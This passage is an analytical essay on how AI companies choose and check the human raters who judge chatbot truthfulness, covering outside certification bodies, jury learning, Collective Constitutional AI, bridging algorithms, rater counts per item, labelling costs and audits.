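He recommends relying on evidence for the dose, because designers know no more about it than raters do and probably less than a pharmacist. A company could have two pharmacists look up the dose independently and bring in a third if they disagreed. It shouldn't test them against its own staff's answers unless the staff had a reliable source. If the pharmacists kept disagreeing, the question might lack a detail such as the patient's weight.

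For the election, Coyne recommends authority. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the public should have a say because a decision to refuse raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

Joe Biden won the 2020 election, and no panel needs to vote on that. Whether a chatbot should answer when asked who won is a question of policy, which a representative panel could reasonably decide. But if 55% of the panel preferred a refusal and the company complied, the chatbot would withhold a well-established fact from everyone, and some users might take the refusal as a sign that the result is in doubt. The company could avoid this by asking the panel to decide something narrower, such as how much the chatbot should say about the dispute after stating the result. Coyne's view allows such limits, since he doesn't think representatives must have unlimited discretion.

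Coyne's main recommendation is to stop collecting one overall preference and to use separate raters and instructions for each quality. The company could settle matters of style itself, because it has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Using separate raters would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone when the two conflict, a question Coyne leaves open.

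### Outside judges of truthfulness

Even if a company chooses its raters well, it is still deciding who judges its own product. Evans and colleagues propose outside institutions for part of this work. Adjudication bodies would rule on individual statements that someone had challenged, and certification bodies would assess whether a whole system was reliably truthful. Either the industry or a government could set up these bodies.

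These bodies would look for "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A chatbot would violate this standard if it recommended ten times the maximum dose printed in every reference work, but probably not if it gave a dose that regulators had lowered an hour earlier. Nobody would have to establish what the chatbot believed or whether the user was harmed, and the standard could rise as systems improved.

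Evans and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection, that a political group could capture such a body and use it for propaganda or censorship. Even a well-meaning body could make current mistakes harder to correct. For example, a 16th-century body might have certified only chatbots that recommended leeches for a fever. Their suggested safeguards include letting AI systems propose alternative views, not tying adjudicators too closely to precedent, and ruling only against egregious untruths.

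Critics doubt this would be enough. Decentralised bodies modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets might be harder to capture because many people contribute to them. But people already accuse Wikipedia and universities of left-wing bias, and prediction markets work only for questions that events settle fairly soon, such as who will win an election, and not for questions such as why two groups have different incomes.

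Defenders reply that capture is a matter of degree, and that most questions people ask an AI, such as how to fix a program or whether to rent a particular flat, have little to do with politics. That is fair, but it also means a captured body could look very accurate. Suppose 5% of the statements it judges are political, and it judges 80% of those and 99% of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy is 98%. The bias would show up only if someone scored the political statements separately.

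Another worry is that people would trust a certified chatbot more, so a captured certifier could do more harm than a chatbot people didn't trust. Users could choose among competing certifiers, but each political camp might then adopt its own. The proposal is still conceptual, so there are no results showing how often these problems would occur.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning leaves the choice of raters with the developer but makes it explicit. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each person who had labelled a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer fills a jury of, for example, 12 seats by specifying characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. The program draws labellers who match, predicts their ratings, repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury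 that would reverse a decision.

To test the method, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for a filter that detects toxic comments, and could analyse 16 of their designs. The labellers in the original dataset were 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the original share of non-White members, and their decisions differed from a standard filter's in 13.6% of cases on average. The changes tended to affect comments people already disagreed about. Two random labellers disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37.2% on the others.

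The juries may not account for all of the 13.6%, because the standard filter also worked differently and was less accurate at predicting people's average ratings. Gordon and colleagues could have separated the two effects by also running their own method with the dataset's original mix of people.

They acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They propose publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try other juries in a public version of the tool. They compare this to American courts, where a party can object when the other side removes a juror for an impermissible reason. Publication would make a biased jury easier to criticise, but the developer could still use it.

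Coyne classifies jury learning as authority, which seems generous. On his account, representatives' authority must not depend on the designers' wishes, but in jury learning the developer allocates the jury seats. The label would fit better if the jury had to match the population or if someone other than the developer chose it.

Jury learning is also riskier for facts than for toxicity. A developer who didn't like the verdict on a drug dose could change the jury's mix of men and women until the verdict changed, without any new evidence. A jury of pharmacists would make more sense, but the program only predicts what they would say, and for a new medicine it would be better to ask them.

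### Rules written by the public

Members of the public can also write the principles that a model learns to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The organisers chose participants to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements.

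The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't meet, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events. This left 275 statements. Software then sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted, with about two thirds in one and one third in the other. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the other group that agreed.

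Suppose that 99% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its overall support is about 87%, but its score is 0.99 × 0.65 = 0.64. A statement with 86% support in both groups has slightly less overall support but a higher score, 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The organisers set the cut-off at about 0.72 so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

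The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested, such as age and religion, and the two did equally well on mathematics and on a broad test of knowledge. On contentious topics, the first model tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer.

So letting the public write the principles didn't make the model noticeably less knowledgeable. We have less reason to think it made the model more truthful. Participants asked for truthful and honest answers, but Anthropic's researchers presumably wanted those too.

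*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this, because the smaller group can block a statement. But it doesn't protect people in this way if their views don't form a group of their own, which matters more when the software finds only two groups.

A second objection is that the principles the public chooses may have little effect on the model trained on them. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows individual principles in its constitution, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of this.

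The organisers also kept some influence. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, and decided which contributions were irrelevant. They published these decisions along with the data, so outsiders can at least dispute them. OpenAI's request for public comments on its Model Spec involves a different kind of selection, because people who respond to such requests are likely to have unusually strong views.

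### When opponents agree

Multiplying the two groups' support is a form of bridging, a method that favours statements approved by people who usually disagree. The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes.

Bridging can also work without dividing people into groups. A computer can fit this model to a large set of ratings:

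rating ≈ μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

Here μ is the average rating, and the rater intercept measures how generous a rater is. The rater factor is each person's position on a line that the model derives only from the ratings, and that line often turns out to run from the political left to the right. The note factor measures how much a note's ratings depend on the rater's position on that line. The note intercept is the approval that remains after the model accounts for the other terms, and only that approval counts in the note's favour.

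In an invented example, μ is 0.5 and all raters are equally generous. Four in five raters are on the left, with a factor of +1, and the rest are on the right, with a factor of −1. The note intercept is then the average of the two sides' approval, minus 0.5.

| Note | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Approval overall | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing policy | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.05 |
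| Fair summary of the policy | 70% | 60% | 68% | 0.15 |
| True claim that humans cause most recent warming | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.10 |
| Myth that most body heat escapes through the head | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.25 |

A simple count of approvals ranks the attack above the fair summary because most raters are on the left. Bridging reverses that order, as intended. But it also scores the myth highest, because both sides believe it, and the true claim about warming lower, because one side rejects it. Approval across parties shows that a claim doesn't depend on one side's loyalties, but the claim can still be false.

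AI companies could use bridging to find wording that both sides consider fair, but they would still need people who can check the facts.

### How many raters per question?

Test designers commonly collect one to five ratings per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) asked whether that is enough to tell which of two models is better in *Forest vs Tree*, a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google. They used five real sets of labels to simulate one model that answers exactly as people do and another whose answers are somewhat distorted. They then looked for the smallest total number of labels that would reliably reveal the better model.

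The table gives that total for two ways of scoring a model. The number in brackets is how many raters per item worked best at that total.

| Labels | Matching the majority's verdict | Matching the spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive text | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
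| Tweets about jobs, another question | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

One or two raters per item were best for finding the majority's verdict in four of the five cases, because the money was better spent on more items. Capturing the spread of opinion took many more raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that researchers often need more than ten raters per item, but can manage with about 1,000 labels in total if they divide them well.

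The very high numbers in the last column shouldn't be read as recommendations. With 1,000 labels and 120 raters per item, a test has only eight items, and 250 labels at 240 per item cover just one. That may work in a simulation where all items come from the same statistical distribution, but a real test of a chatbot has to cover far more subjects. Pandita and colleagues also say they haven't validated their results on newly collected labels.

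*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan and colleagues, 2026) found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common ways of scoring.

The required totals may also be too low, because the original simulation treated every rating as coming from a different person, whereas one strict rater may judge hundreds of items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for groups of raters who judge the same batch of items. For toxic comments, the number of labels needed to compare models by majority verdict rose from 500 to 2,500.

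These labels all concern matters such as toxicity and offence, so applying the results to facts takes some care. A test of drug doses has right answers, so it is more like the majority column, and a company would do better to add questions than to ask ten pharmacists about each one. The pharmacists' random mistakes would largely cancel out over a long test. A second opinion is more useful in training than in testing, because the model may learn from each wrong label.

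Ten people are far too few for a panel that decides policy. If 60% of the public wanted the chatbot to answer the election question, a random panel of ten would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. With 100 people the margin is about 10 points, and with 1,000 it is about 3.

### Costs and audits

Asking more people or better-qualified people costs more, and a rough calculation shows how much. Comparing two answers took WebGPT's contractors about ten minutes. At $50 an hour, roughly what a contractor on Project Lily reported, each label costs about $8. At the $150 an hour that OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers, it costs $25. (Vendors' fees come on top.)

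At these prices, testing is cheap, since 1,000 labels from generalists would cost about $8,300. Labelling 33,000 comparisons for training would cost about $275,000 with one person per comparison, or $2.75 million with ten.

A company could also buy three generalists' labels for the price of one specialist's. If each generalist is right 75% of the time and they err independently, the majority of three is right 84% of the time, so a specialist who is right 90% of the time is a better buy. The specialist's advantage is much larger on popular myths, which most generalists get wrong, because a majority vote then makes the generalists even less accurate. A single generalist is enough for easy questions, which nearly everyone gets right. A company could save money by sending only the difficult questions to specialists, if it can tell which ones they are.

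Someone outside the company would need to check whether it had made these choices well. An auditor could draw 500 labels at random and have qualified people relabel the items, using sources they chose themselves and without seeing the original labels. If 8% of the original labels turned out to be wrong, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points, precise enough to distinguish a careful operation from a careless one. Having two specialists judge each item would cost $25,000 at $25 a label.

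Giving an auditor access is harder, because companies have good reasons to protect users' conversations and their own guidelines, and the auditor has to keep test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to address the problem of models already trained on the test questions. Similar technology might let an auditor examine labels without taking copies, but it wouldn't settle who the auditor should be.

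EU authorities can already ask developers of general-purpose models how they annotated their data, but they have no standard for judging the choice of raters. The certification bodies that Evans and colleagues propose could develop one, though they would risk political capture. An auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, and one appointed by a government may share its politics. Two auditors appointed in different ways could check the same 500 labels and publish every item they disagreed on.
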